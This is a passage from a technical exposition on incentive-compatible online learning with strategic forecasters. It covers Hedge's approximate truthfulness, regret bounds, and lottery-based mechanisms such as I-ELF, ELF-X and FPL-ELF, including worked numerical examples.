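Their theorem covers a family of algorithms called Follow the Regularised Leader. Following the leader means giving all the weight to the expert with the lowest total loss so far, which lets one result overturn everything. A regulariser is a penalty on concentrated weights, and it makes the shifts gradual. If $L_i$ is expert i's total loss so far, the learner picks the weights $\pi$ that maximise

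$$-\eta \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i L_i \;-\; \mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the penalty. Choosing $\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i$ gives exactly the weights of Hedge.

### Close reports and small gains

A reporting plan is strictly dominated if some other plan gives the expert a higher expected payoff whatever its rivals report. Frongillo and colleagues call an algorithm $\gamma$-approximately truthful if every plan that includes a report more than $\gamma$ from the expert's belief in any round is strictly dominated. To report within $\gamma$ of their beliefs, experts only need to avoid strictly dominated plans. They don't need to know their rivals' reports or reach an equilibrium.

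A more common definition of approximate truthfulness requires only that an expert gain very little by lying. This condition is easy to meet but nearly useless here. In the three-forecaster contest described earlier, Alice believes 0.5 and raises her chance of winning from 0 to 0.5 by reporting 1. Suppose the organiser draws the winner at random 99% of the time and applies the highest-score rule the other 1%. Reporting 1 now raises Alice's chance of winning by only 0.005, but she still does better than by reporting honestly, so the organiser still receives a forecast 0.5 away from her belief.

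### The proof for Hedge

Take one expert and one round, and suppose for the moment that the expert knows every other report and the outcome of every other round. Only the current outcome is uncertain. As before, $W_1$ and $W_0$ are the expert's weights in the target round if the event does or does not happen. Under Hedge, each round's loss lowers the logarithm of the expert's odds, $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$, by $\eta$ times that loss, and the weight changes with the log-odds at the rate $w(1-w)$. The expected weight therefore changes with the report p at the rate

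$$2\eta\Big[\,b\,(1-p)\,W_1(1-W_1) \;-\; (1-b)\,p\,W_0(1-W_0)\Big]$$

Setting this to zero gives the best report from the previous section, written here in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; \ln\frac{b}{1-b} \;+\; \ln\frac{W_1(1-W_1)}{W_0(1-W_0)}$$

The last term is the tilt towards the outcome that leaves the expert's weight closer to one half.

The tilt cannot be large. Between the two outcomes, the expert's own loss in this round changes by at most 1, and so does each rival's. The expert's log-odds can therefore differ by at most $2\eta$. The logarithm of $w(1-w)$ never changes faster than the log-odds do, because its slope is $1-2w$, so the tilt is at most $2\eta$ too. Finally, a probability moves at most a quarter as fast as its own log-odds, which leaves

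$$|p-b| \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{2}$$

This limit is tighter than the published limit of $4\eta$, which Frongillo and colleagues get by allowing a tilt of $3\eta$ and converting it into a misreport with a looser inequality. For an expert with belief 0.7 and a step size of 0.05, the published limit permits any report from 0.5 to 0.9, while the log-odds calculation permits only 0.679 to 0.721. The best Hedge reports calculated earlier for such an expert ranged from 0.695 to 0.705.

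The expert does not actually know how the other rounds will turn out. Over T rounds there are $2^{T-1}$ combinations of other outcomes, each with its own best report for the current round. The report that is best on average is hard to find, but the proof does not need it. For each combination, the expected weight has a single peak as the report varies, provided $\eta$ is below one half, and that peak lies within $\gamma$ of the belief $b$, where $\gamma$ is the limit on misreports. A report above $b+\gamma$ is therefore past the peak for every combination. Lowering it to $b+\gamma$ raises the expected weight in all of them, and so on average, whatever probabilities the expert attaches to them. This holds for any reports by the rivals, so the original report is strictly dominated.

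The same step also handles an expert with several target rounds. Unlike exact truthfulness, approximate truthfulness does not need one plan to be best for every target. The best reports differ from target to target, but they all lie in the same narrow band around the belief. Each target's curve decreases as the report moves away from the band, and so does any sum of the curves with non-negative weights, so the best report for the combined targets also lies in the band. This holds whether the expert cares about the next round, the last round, a discounted sum or a mixture that changes over time.

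The proof assumes that each rival's reports are fixed in advance. Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds when experts base their reports on their rivals' earlier ones.

### From misreports to belief regret

The regret bound adds two costs. The standard guarantee for this family puts regret against the reports at no more than $2\eta T + \ln K/\eta$. Misreports of up to $\gamma$ can add at most $2\gamma T$ to this, as shown earlier, and with $\gamma = 4\eta$ that is $8\eta T$. Together,

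$$R_{\text{belief}} \;\le\; 10\,\eta\, T + \frac{\ln K}{\eta}$$

and the step size $\eta = \sqrt{\ln K/(10T)}$ balances the two terms, giving

$$R_{\text{belief}} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{10\,T \ln K}$$

This grows with T and K exactly as it would if every expert were honest. Misreporting costs the learner only a constant factor.

With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the step size is about 0.0048, no undominated report is further than 0.019 from the belief, and belief regret is at most 960, or just under 0.1 a round. The tighter limit on misreports, combined with the textbook regret bound for Hedge, $\eta T/8 + \ln K/\eta$, improves all of this:

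| K = 10, T = 10,000 | Published constants | Tighter constants |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.0048 | 0.0143 |
| Largest misreport | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| Limit on belief regret | 960 | 322 |

For comparison, the Weighted-Score Update has a bound of 303 for the same game, and that bound holds only for myopic experts.

Even these figures are based on a pessimistic estimate of the damage from misreports. The published 960 includes 384 for misreports that go the wrong way in every round. But if the best expert's beliefs are the true probabilities, a misreport of size $d$ increases its loss by $d^2$ a round on average, so 10,000 misreports of 0.019 add about 4 in total.

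The published proof has minor errors in its constants. The constant $\alpha$ limits how sharply an expert's weight can curve as its score changes, and the paper sets it to 2 for Hedge in one place and to 1/2 in another. The correct value is 1, because the ratio displayed in the proof equals $1/|1-2w|$, which is never below 1. This doesn't affect the result, since the proof uses $\alpha$ only to require a step size below $\alpha/2$, and even the smallest of the three values allows step sizes up to 1/4. The inequality that turns the tilt into $4\eta$ also fails for step sizes above 1/9, although the paper claims it up to 1/4. The direct bound of $\eta/2$ covers those larger step sizes. They also don't matter in practice, because the regret bound $2\sqrt{10\,T\ln K}$ is smaller than T, the largest regret possible, only when T exceeds $40\ln K$, and the step size is then below 0.05.

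### Other penalties, and noise

The guarantee can fail under a different penalty. Frongillo and colleagues point out that half the sum of squared weights, a common alternative to entropy, does not meet their conditions, because an expert who is far behind gets a weight of zero and small improvements leave it at zero.

Under this penalty, an expert may misreport badly however small the step size. With two experts, an expert's weight is $\frac12 + \frac{\eta}{2}(L_{\text{rival}} - L_{\text{own}})$, cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the expert's total loss exceeds its rival's by exactly $1/\eta$, so its weight is zero. It believes the event has probability 0.7, and its rival reports 1. If the event happens, the rival has no loss and the expert's weight stays at zero whatever it reported. If the event does not happen, the rival loses 1 and the expert's weight becomes $\frac{\eta}{2}(1-p^2)$, where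 $p$ is the expert's report. This weight is highest at $p = 0$, so the expert reports 0 although it believes 0.7. Frongillo and colleagues suspect that only penalties resembling entropy will work.

Instead of using the penalty, the learner can add random noise to each expert's total score and select the expert with the highest noisy total. Privacy researchers use this method, called "report noisy max", because the winner's identity reveals little about any single forecast. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the method is $\gamma$-approximately truthful if the noise follows a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential curve) with scale $4/\gamma$.

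The incentive to misreport depends on the shape of the noise. An expert is selected only if its noise exceeds some threshold, which moves by at most 2 points between the two outcomes. Over that distance, the density of Laplace noise with scale $s$ changes by a factor of at most $e^{2/s}$, however far behind the expert is. The density of Gaussian noise falls by larger factors over the same distance further into the tail. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, an expert 400 points short of the threshold can have an incentive to shift its report by up to about 2 in log-odds, enough to move it from 0.5 to 0.88.

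### A single prize

Hedge can also pick the winner of a contest, if the organiser computes the weights once after the last event and draws a single forecaster from them. Frongillo and colleagues measure a forecaster's accuracy as one minus the average squared distance between its beliefs and the true probabilities, and they ask how many events an organiser needs to pick someone within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With a step size of $\varepsilon/40$, Hedge does so with probability at least $1-\delta$ if there are at least

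$$\frac{200 \ln(2K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

events.

The proof starts from a gap of $\varepsilon$ between the best forecaster and a bad one. Misreports can shift each forecaster's average score by at most $8\eta = \varepsilon/5$, and chance in the outcomes can shift each by another $\varepsilon/5$. Together these shifts reduce the gap by at most $4\varepsilon/5$. Over that many events, the remaining $\varepsilon/5$ is large enough that Hedge's random draw almost never selects a bad forecaster.

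Any rule needs at least on the order of $\ln K/\varepsilon^2$ events, even if it sees every forecaster's true beliefs. If one of two forecasters always reports 1 and the other always reports 0, picking the better one means finding out whether a coin lands heads slightly more or slightly less than half the time, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour does not increase the order of the number of events needed in this setting.

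That is true of the growth rate, but the constant is large. For the 442 entrants they count in Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 196,000 events. If everyone were honest, the highest-score rule would need about 1,800. Using the $\eta/2$ limit on misreports in the same proof allows a larger step size and reduces the requirement for Hedge to about 24,000. The real contest had 67 games. At the published step size of 0.0025, an entrant who forecast all 67 perfectly would be at most 1.18 times as likely to win as one who got them all completely wrong, so Hedge would choose the winner of such a short contest almost at random.

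### Choosing several experts at once

Contests often reward a group, such as the top 2% in the Good Judgment Project. In *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, Omid Sadeghi and Maryam Fazel study a learner that picks m of the K experts in each round. Running the Weighted-Score Update with every possible group as a single expert would require about 75 million weights just to choose 5 experts from 100. They propose two algorithms that need less computation.

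In one such algorithm, the noisy-leader method, the learner adds noise to each expert's total loss and picks the m experts with the lowest results. With Laplace noise of scale s, an expert's best report is within $2/(s-2)$ of its belief, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln(K/m)}$ when the learner's payoff is the average score of the chosen group. Sadeghi and Fazel prove the limit on misreports for experts who care about the next round and state without proof that it extends to any non-negative combination of later rounds. The extension is sound if the expert regards the rounds as independent, because once the other rounds are fixed, selection in a later round poses the same problem as selection in the next one, as it does under Hedge.

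The other algorithm runs m copies of the Weighted-Score Update, one for each place in the group. Sadeghi and Fazel present it as exactly truthful, but only for the next round. It cannot be truthful over longer horizons, because with m = 1 it is the Weighted-Score Update, which is not truthful over two rounds. Its regret also has an extra factor of about $\sqrt{m}$.

They also apply this second algorithm to a payoff of one minus the product of the chosen experts' losses, under which a group does well if any member does well. The proof of truthfulness has a gap for this payoff. An expert's reward in one of the copies is its own score multiplied by the losses of the members already chosen. The proof relies on the expert being unable to change this multiplier, but the multiplier also depends on the outcome. Suppose the learner is filling the second of two places, the first member reported 0.1,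 and an expert believes the event has probability 0.5. The expert's score is multiplied by 0.81 if the event happens and by only 0.01 if it does not. It is therefore rewarded mostly for being right when the first member is wrong, and its best report for that place is 0.99. When the payoff is the average score, the multiplier is constant and the problem does not arise.

Sadeghi and Fazel tested both algorithms on FiveThirtyEight's contest for the 2022–23 American football season. The researchers drew groups of 20 and 100 from the 274 entrants, out of 9,982, who forecast all 284 games, and the learner picked five each time. To imitate strategic behaviour under the noisy-leader method, they moved each forecast by a random amount within the theoretical limit. The two algorithms had similar regret. With Sadeghi and Fazel's recommended noise, the formula gives wide limits, about 0.16 for groups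 of 20 and 0.26 for groups of 100. Because random shifts tend to cancel out and strategic ones may not, the test is weak evidence of how much real misreporting would harm the learner.

### Where the guarantee stops

The published theorem assumes a yes-or-no event and the quadratic loss. For Hedge with the quadratic loss, the same calculation extends the result to more than two outcomes. Frongillo and colleagues were unsure what would happen in that case, and Komiyama and colleagues, whose 2025 paper is the main follow-up, also call the extension unclear. The loss here is half the sum of the squared errors over the possible outcomes, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The best probability to report for outcome $o$ is proportional to $b_o\,W_o(1-W_o)$, where $b_o$ is the expert's belief and $W_o$ is its weight in the target round if $o$ occurs. The tilt between any two outcomes is at most $2\eta$,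 as before, and each reported probability stays within $\eta/2$ of the belief.

Komiyama and colleagues also object that the 2021 result uses a weak model of beliefs, in which experts have views about the outcomes but not about how their rivals' reports relate to them. For example, an expert might think that a rival knows better, and expect the rival to report a high probability when the event is going to happen. The $2\eta$ limit on the tilt still holds for Hedge in this case, because a rival's loss differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes, even if the rival's report varies with the outcome.

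Correlation between rounds is a greater threat. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, work out how much of it Hedge can tolerate. They assume that each event is strongly correlated only with events in its own block, which contains at most B events, and that knowing every outcome outside the block would change the event's probability by less than c. In US House elections, for example, each state's races might form a block, with the national mood accounting for c. Misreports are then at most $4B\eta + c$, and the number of events needed to find a near-best forecaster grows with $B^2$. If c is large, no number of events is enough. For example, suppose a single hidden coin toss sets the probability of every event to either 1/4 or 3/4. Before the toss is known, each event has probability 1/2, so a forecaster who always reports 1/2 is correct.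 Over many events, though, that forecaster will score worse than a rival who always reports 1/4 or one who always reports 3/4, depending on the toss.

They argue that online learning mostly avoids this problem, because experts see each outcome before they make the next forecast and can update their beliefs. That is enough for a myopic expert, but a forward-looking expert has another problem, because the current outcome may indicate how the rest of the game will go. Komiyama and colleagues describe an expert that can compete only if its rival does badly in the first round, because the rival would then keep doing badly. That expert should report as if the rival were certain to do badly in the first round.

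Under Hedge, the resulting misreport can be very large at any step size if the game is long enough. Suppose an expert believes the first event has probability 0.5. If the event happens, the expert is sure that its rivals will do badly later and that its own final weight will be 0.99. If it does not happen, the expert's final weight will be 0.5. A slightly better score in the first round raises the final weight about 25 times as much in the second case, so the expert's best report is 0.04.

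The limit of $\eta/2$ also requires full information. Under bandit feedback, losses are usually divided by the selection probability, so a loss of 1 counts as 100 for an expert selected 1% of the time, and the argument that no outcome moves a score by more than 1 fails. Sadeghi and Fazel describe their noisy-leader method as approximately truthful under bandit feedback, but their proof relies on the same limit of 1. Komiyama and colleagues, writing two years later, knew of no earlier low-regret algorithm for forward-looking experts under bandit feedback, even an approximately truthful one.

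Finally, approximate truthfulness leaves experts with some reason to study their rivals, which only an exactly truthful algorithm removes entirely. For contests, Frongillo and colleagues suggest a step size smaller than $\varepsilon/40$, the value that minimises the required number of events. Experts then gain less from strategising, but the contest needs more events, and they leave open which step size would stop strategising in practice. For online learning, consider the game with ten experts and 10,000 rounds, at a step size of 0.0048. By the approximate Hedge formula from the previous section, an expert who misreported optimally in every round would raise its chance of final selection by less than 1 in 100,000.

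## Lotteries that make honesty optimal for every future round

Under Hedge, experts report close to their beliefs, but an expert can still gain a little by studying its rivals. A learner can remove that gain by holding a lottery for every event. An expert's chance of winning each lottery falls linearly with its own loss, so under a proper loss, honest reporting gives it the best chance. The learner then follows whichever expert has won the most lotteries. Witkowski and colleagues proposed this for forecasting contests in 2018, and Komiyama and colleagues turned it into a learning algorithm with a regret guarantee in 2025.

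### One event, one draw

A contest needs some randomness to make honesty strictly better than every alternative. With one event and the rivals' reports fixed, a forecaster's report can have only four results under a rule without randomness: the forecaster wins whatever happens, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it does not, or never wins. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so many different reports must have the same result, and a forecaster with one of those beliefs loses nothing by reporting another. Witkowski and colleagues use this counting argument to prove that no deterministic contest is strictly truthful, for any number of events.

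Their lottery gives each forecaster a chance of winning that depends on its own loss and on the average loss of the others, an idea they took from a 2004 scoring rule by Kilgour and Gerchak:

$$f_i = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \ell_i + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \ell_j\right)$$

Each expert starts with a chance of 1/K, which rises if its loss is below the others' average and falls if it is above. The chances always sum to one, so the organiser never has to rescale them.

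Take two forecasters with beliefs 0.7 and 0.4 who both report honestly under the quadratic loss:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.09 and 0.36 | 0.49 and 0.16 |
| First forecaster's chance | 0.635 | 0.335 |
| Second forecaster's chance | 0.365 | 0.665 |

The first forecaster thinks the left-hand column has probability 0.7 and the second thinks it has probability 0.4, and each expects to win with probability 0.545. If the first reports 0.8 instead, its chance of winning becomes 0.66 in the left-hand column and 0.26 in the right-hand column, so its expected chance falls to 0.54. A misreport of size $d$ lowers a forecaster's expected chance of winning by $d^2/K$. The rivals' losses also enter the formula, but a forecaster cannot change them, so it should be honest even if it suspects that a rival knows more than it does. Its attitude to risk makes no difference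 either, since there is only one prize to win or lose.

The lottery is closely related to the Weighted-Score Update, the rule that is truthful for one round. Starting from equal weights, one step of that update with a step size of $K/(K-1)$ gives exactly the chances above. But the Weighted-Score Update applies the next step to the new weights, so one round's result changes how much the next round matters, which tempts forward-looking experts to misreport. A lottery can instead start from equal chances for every event.

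A single draw is a poor way to find a good forecaster. If the true probability in the example is 0.7, the first forecaster is exactly right but wins only 54.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for two forecasters and one event, under mild technical conditions, no truthful rule selects the more accurate one more often than this lottery does. With K forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/K, so a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. An organiser can average each forecaster's losses over many events before making the draw. Honesty stays optimal even if the events are correlated, because the chance of winning remains linear in every loss, but the 2/K limit still applies.

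### A point for every event

The organiser can hold a separate draw for each event, award one point to the winner of each, and give the prize to whoever has the most points, so that skill accumulates across events. Witkowski and colleagues call this the Independent-Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (I-ELF). Their 2018 paper called it ELF, and Frongillo and colleagues still use the older name.

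Honesty remains optimal however many events there are. Consider expert i in the current round, and fix any later target. Let A be its probability of finishing with the most points if it wins the current draw, and let B be the same probability if a rival wins the draw, averaged over the rivals. A is larger than B, because a point for the expert is better than a point for somebody else. Under the formula above, raising the expert's loss by a small amount x lowers its own chance of the current point by x/K and shares that chance equally among its rivals. Its chance of finishing first therefore falls by

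$$\frac{x\,(A - B)}{K}$$

A and B depend only on the other rounds. Because the organiser draws separately for each event, an expert who believes the rounds are independent expects the same A and B whether or not the current event happens. The expert's chance of selection is therefore linear in its own loss, with the same slope for both outcomes, so it maximises that chance by minimising its expected loss. Changing the target round changes only the size of A − B, so the same report is best for every target round and for any mixture of them.

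In the two-round game where the Weighted-Score Update fails, expert 1 has beliefs 0.7 and 0.6, its rival reports 0.4 and 0, and expert 1 wants to be selected after both events. Under the lottery, it expects to win the second draw with probability 0.68. If it wins the first draw, its chance of selection is 0.84, counting a tie as half a win. If the rival wins the first draw, expert 1's chance is 0.34. Its overall chance is 0.34 plus half its chance of winning the first draw, which comes to 0.6125 with an honest report. Reporting 0.6944 on the first event, the best misreport under the Weighted-Score Update with a step size of 0.5, lowers that overall chance by about 8 millionths.

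For honesty to be strictly better than the alternatives, A must be greater than B, which means the current point must have some chance of deciding the contest. Plain I-ELF does not guarantee this. If one of two experts is certain and right while the other is certain and wrong, the first is sure to win the point. After enough such points, the second can no longer win the contest and has no reason to be honest. Multiplying every loss by a number just below 1 fixes this, because every expert then has some chance of winning every point.

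### From a contest to a learner

Freeman and colleagues pointed out that any contest can become an online algorithm. Before each round, the learner runs the contest on all events so far and follows the winner. If the contest is truthful for any number of events, the online algorithm is truthful for every target round.

The learner makes new draws for all past events in each round. Keeping the old points and adding one draw per round would give each expert the same chance of selection in any given round as redrawing does, but an expert's prospects could then depend on its past luck. An expert who knew it was five points behind with one round to go could not be selected whatever it reported, and would have no reason to be honest. When the learner redraws everything, a lead in points never settles a later selection. The extra work is small, at about 50 million draws over 10,000 rounds.

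Truthfulness alone does not give the learner low regret, and the direct online version of I-ELF can do very badly. Suppose one expert always reports 0, another always reports 1, and the event happens only in odd rounds. Their losses are then 1 and 0 in odd rounds and 0 and 1 in even rounds. In each round, the formula gives the point with certainty to the expert who did better in that round, so the learner just follows the leader.

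After each odd round, expert 2 is one point ahead, so the learner follows it in the next round and loses 1. After each even round, the experts are tied, so the learner picks one at random and loses 0.5 on average. Over T rounds, the learner loses 0.75T and each expert loses 0.5T, so the learner's regret grows linearly, at 0.25T. The example depends on having only two experts, because with three or more, no expert is certain to win a point.

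ELF-X, the version Freeman and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes one small change. It compares each expert's loss with the average over the whole panel, including the expert itself:

$$f_i = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \ell_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_j\right)$$

Every expert's chance of winning the point now lies between $1/K^2$ and $(2K-1)/K^2$. With two experts, that is between one quarter and three quarters, so in the alternating example the worse expert wins the point a quarter of the time. Over many rounds the experts' totals drift apart by chance, so the single point that misled the learner before seldom decides who leads. Treating the totals as normally distributed gives a regret of about $0.23\sqrt{T}$ on that sequence, or 23 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 2,500 for the unmodified version.

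Freeman and colleagues had no proof that ELF-X has low regret on every sequence, so they included it in their test of the Weighted-Score Update and Hedge on FiveThirtyEight's football forecasts. The test used two data sets, one with the 302 complete forecasters mentioned earlier and one with 375. They reported that ELF-X's regret diminished in practice.

A season of 267 games is too short to tell much about a lottery. With a panel of ten, each expert ends with about 27 points, give or take 5. An expert whose loss is 0.02 a game below the panel's average earns, on average, only about half a point more than the others, so ELF-X chooses almost at random. Even if a learner did choose at random, its average regret would fall during the season, because the best expert's early lead is largely luck and shrinks as a share of the games played.

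### Penalty points

FPL-ELF, the algorithm that Komiyama and colleagues published in February 2025, was the first to be exactly truthful for forward-looking experts and provably no-regret. Before each round, the learner does the following for every past event:

1. It picks one expert at random as the candidate, each with chance 1/K.
2. It gives the candidate a penalty point with probability $\frac12 + \frac14 \ell$, where $\ell$ is the candidate's loss on that event. Otherwise nobody gets a point.

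It then follows the expert with the fewest penalty points. A tiny random number added to each total at the start breaks ties.

In the earlier example, with reports of 0.7 and 0.4, the chances of a penalty are:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.261 | 0.311 |
| Second expert | 0.295 | 0.270 |
| Nobody | 0.444 | 0.419 |

Raising an expert's loss by x makes a penalty for that expert more likely by x/(4K) and a draw with no penalty less likely by the same amount, without changing any rival's chance of a penalty. The expert prefers no penalty to one, so it wants the lowest expected loss, whatever its target round. Because every draw is uncertain, one penalty point always has some chance of deciding the selection, which makes honesty strictly best.

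The same reasoning works for events with more than two outcomes, as long as the loss is proper and lies between 0 and 1. Rescaling the quadratic loss to this range multiplies the regret bound by at most 2, because the reported probabilities sum to one and so the squared errors sum to at most 2. Komiyama and colleagues warn that the loss can be as large as m for m outcomes, which would make the factor m, but this overstates both the loss and the factor.

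Honesty is exactly optimal, but the incentive for it is weak. Suppose ten equally good experts have forecast 1,000 events, and one of them misreports by 0.1 on the latest. About 2% of the time, one penalty point would decide whether that expert is selected. The misreport raises the probability of a penalty by only 0.00025, so it lowers the expert's chance of selection by about 5 in a million. Even a slight outside interest in the forecast could outweigh that.

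### Why the learner's regret stays low

The letters FPL stand for Follow the Perturbed Leader, the standard name for the noisy-leader method, and the lottery is a version of it. Suppose the learner replaces an expert's loss in each round with

$$\tilde\ell = 4K\,W - 2$$

where W is 1 if the expert got a penalty point and 0 otherwise. The average of $\tilde\ell$ is exactly the expert's true loss, and the expert with the fewest penalty points is the one with the lowest total of $\tilde\ell$. With ten experts, a loss of 0.25 becomes −2 in about 94% of rounds and 38 in the rest.

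Ordinary algorithms of this kind add noise once, in an amount the designer chooses. Here the noise builds up every round, like a random walk, and the designer cannot reduce it without changing the lottery. After 10,000 rounds with ten experts, an expert whose true total loss is 2,500 has a noisy total that is typically off by about 920.

To bound the regret, Komiyama and colleagues analyse a version of FPL-ELF that keeps its old draws. In any single round, this version selects each expert with the same probability as FPL-ELF, so the two have the same expected regret if the losses are fixed in advance. The losses are fixed in advance when experts are honest, because their reports are then their beliefs.

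They compare this learner with an imaginary one that always follows the expert who will lead after the current round. The imaginary learner has essentially no regret on the noisy losses. The real learner does worse only in rounds where the leader changes, and then by at most 4K, the full range of a noisy loss. The regret is therefore at most 4K times the expected number of leader changes, plus a term for the noise in the experts' totals.

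Penalty points keep the number of changes low. The leader can lose its place only if it gets a penalty itself, and it is the candidate in only 1 round out of K. A rival must also be within one point of it. The factor of 1/K cancels the K in the cost of a change, which leaves

$$R \;\le\; 4\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{a rival is within one point}) \;+\; 16\sqrt{TK\ln K} \;+\; 3$$

If the learner awarded prizes instead, the leader would be sure to keep its lead only when it won the draw, about 1 round in K, because a point for any close rival could let that rival overtake it. The factor of 1/K would not appear, and the same argument would give a much weaker bound.

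Rivals come within one point of the leader less and less often. After t rounds the experts' totals are spread over a range of about $\sqrt{t/K}$ points, so the chance that the top two are within one point of each other is of order $\sqrt{K/t}$. Adding this up over T rounds gives a total of order $\sqrt{TK}$. The difficult part of the proof is making this rigorous when an expert's penalty probability differs from round to round. Komiyama and colleagues do so by comparing the total with a simpler one, in which nearly every probability is at one end of its range. Their final bound is of order $\sqrt{TK}\,\log T$. They believe the logarithm comes from their method of proof and that the algorithm does better.

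For games of ordinary length the bound gives no information. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the second term alone is about 7,680. For the first term, the proof says something useful about close rivals only when

$$24 + \sqrt{8x\ln(2K^2 t)} \;<\; \frac{x}{24}, \qquad x = \frac{t}{2K}$$

At t = 10,000, x is 500 and the right side is about 21, less than the 24 on the left. The condition therefore fails in all 10,000 rounds, and the proof bounds each probability only by 1, which makes the first term 40,000. The total of about 47,700 is nearly five times the learner's largest possible loss. The condition first holds after about 1.8 million rounds, and with the proof's constants, the bound on the probability stays above 1 for more than a billion rounds.

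The actual regret must be far smaller. Suppose one expert's loss is lower than that of nine equal rivals by a fixed amount in every round. If this gap is tiny, choosing the wrong expert adds little regret, and if it is large, the learner soon finds the right one. A rough calculation, which treats the noise as normally distributed and does not come from the published work, puts the worst gap for FPL-ELF at about 0.22 a round, with a regret of roughly 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. For ELF-X the worst gap is about 0.07 and the regret roughly 350, because its noise is only about a third as large. Hedge has a proven regret limit of 322 in a game of this size, which holds for every sequence of outcomes and includes any regret caused by misreporting.

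Of the two lottery algorithms, the one with the proof seems to perform worse. Some of its noise comes from the range of ½ to ¾, which was chosen for the proof because it keeps a candidate's chance of a penalty from varying much. The proof of truthfulness also allows many other choices, including a penalty probability equal to the loss, but nobody appears to have compared them on real forecasts.

### What exact honesty costs

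Contests bring out the cost of the lottery most clearly, because the organiser gets only one selection. Frongillo and colleagues asked how many events I-ELF needs to select a forecaster whose accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The original analysis gave a number that grows with $K^2$. They reduced this to

$$\frac{5(K-1)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4(K-1)}{\delta}$$

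The improvement comes from a tighter bound on how much a forecaster's total can vary by chance. Each forecaster wins a given point with probability at most 2/K, so the variance of its total over m events is at most 2m/K, whereas the earlier proof allowed for a variance proportional to m.

For the 442 entrants in Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the old formula requires about 407 million events and the new one requires 2.3 million. Hedge's published formula requires about 196,000.

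No analysis can remove the factor of K. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster among K − 1 who are certain and wrong about everything. The perfect forecaster wins each point with probability 2/K, and each of the others wins it with probability just under 1/K. With so many others, one of them is likely to win more points by luck, and for large K the organiser needs more than $(K/4)\ln K$ events to be reasonably sure of selecting the perfect forecaster. With 442 entrants that is about 670 events. The real contest had 67 games, over which the perfect forecaster would win 0.3 points on average and take the prize about 1% of the time. The same lower bound applies to every symmetric, truthful contest that awards one point per event by independent draws and selects the entrant with the highest total.

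In online learning, FPL-ELF has regret of order $\sqrt{TK}$, compared with $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for Hedge. Ignoring constants and a factor of $\log T$, the ratio is about 2 for ten experts and 12 for a thousand. FPL-ELF's regret is higher because it uses only one expert's loss from each past event, the candidate's, and ignores the other K − 1 reports.

Komiyama and colleagues prove that giving every expert its own draw on every event, with the same penalty probability of $\frac12 + \frac14\ell$, makes honesty suboptimal, even with two experts and two rounds. The separate draws would remove the extra factor of $\sqrt K$ if the experts were always honest.

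In their example, expert 1 believes that each event has probability 0.5. It expects its rival to report 1 in the first round and to forecast the second event perfectly. Since the rival will probably do better in the second round, expert 1 needs to be ahead after the first, and it gains little from a first round in which both get a penalty. The rival is more likely to get a penalty if the first event does not happen, so expert 1 most wants to avoid one in that case. Under the quadratic loss, its best first report is about 0.495, slightly below its true belief, so the algorithm is no longer exactly truthful.

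The problem arises because the same outcome settles both draws. An expert's chance of selection then depends on the product of its own loss and its rival's. Since the rival's loss differs between the two outcomes, the slope in the expert's own loss is no longer constant. With a single candidate, only one of the two losses counts, so the product never arises.

Komiyama and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that every algorithm that is exactly truthful for forward-looking experts has a belief regret of at least order $\sqrt{TK}$ on some sequence. If they are right, exact truthfulness increases worst-case regret by a factor of about $\sqrt{K/\ln K}$ compared with Hedge, which is approximately truthful, whatever lottery is used.

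One can also doubt how much exact honesty helps a learner that averages the reports. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which forecasters have some shared and some private information. In that model, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. Exaggeration helps because a simple average gives too much weight to the shared information. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average and can make good use of honest reports.

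### Seeing only one report

Komiyama and colleagues adapt their lottery to bandit feedback by having the learner gather information in some rounds and use it in others. In each round, the learner explores with probability $\varepsilon$, selecting an expert uniformly at random and recording the loss. Otherwise it holds the penalty lottery on the recorded rounds alone, with the expert selected in each round as that round's candidate, and follows the expert with the fewest points.

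A report in a round without exploration does not affect any later selection, but experts are still honest if they must report before they learn the result of the coin flip. The learner cannot also use the reports from rounds without exploration, because an expert's chance of being selected in those rounds depends on its earlier results. If the learner used them, a good report today would change how often the expert's later reports count, and the draws would no longer be independent.

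With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the recommended $\varepsilon = (K/T)^{1/3}$ is 0.1, so the learner explores in about 1,000 rounds and sees each expert about 100 times. The regret is of order $T^{2/3}K^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Myopic experts allow a better rate, but the bandit version of the Weighted-Score Update doesn't achieve it. Its regret is also of order $T^{2/3}$, and Mortazavi and colleagues proved that this algorithm can't do better. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* traces the problem to rarely selected experts. The update is a straight-line approximation to Hedge that is accurate when losses are small. But the learner divides an expert's loss by its selection probability, so the loss of an expert selected 2% of the time becomes 50 times larger and the approximation becomes poor.

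The repair is to shrink each observed loss slightly before dividing. If the learner selected the expert with probability $\tilde\pi$, it uses

$$\ell\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{\tilde\pi}\right)$$

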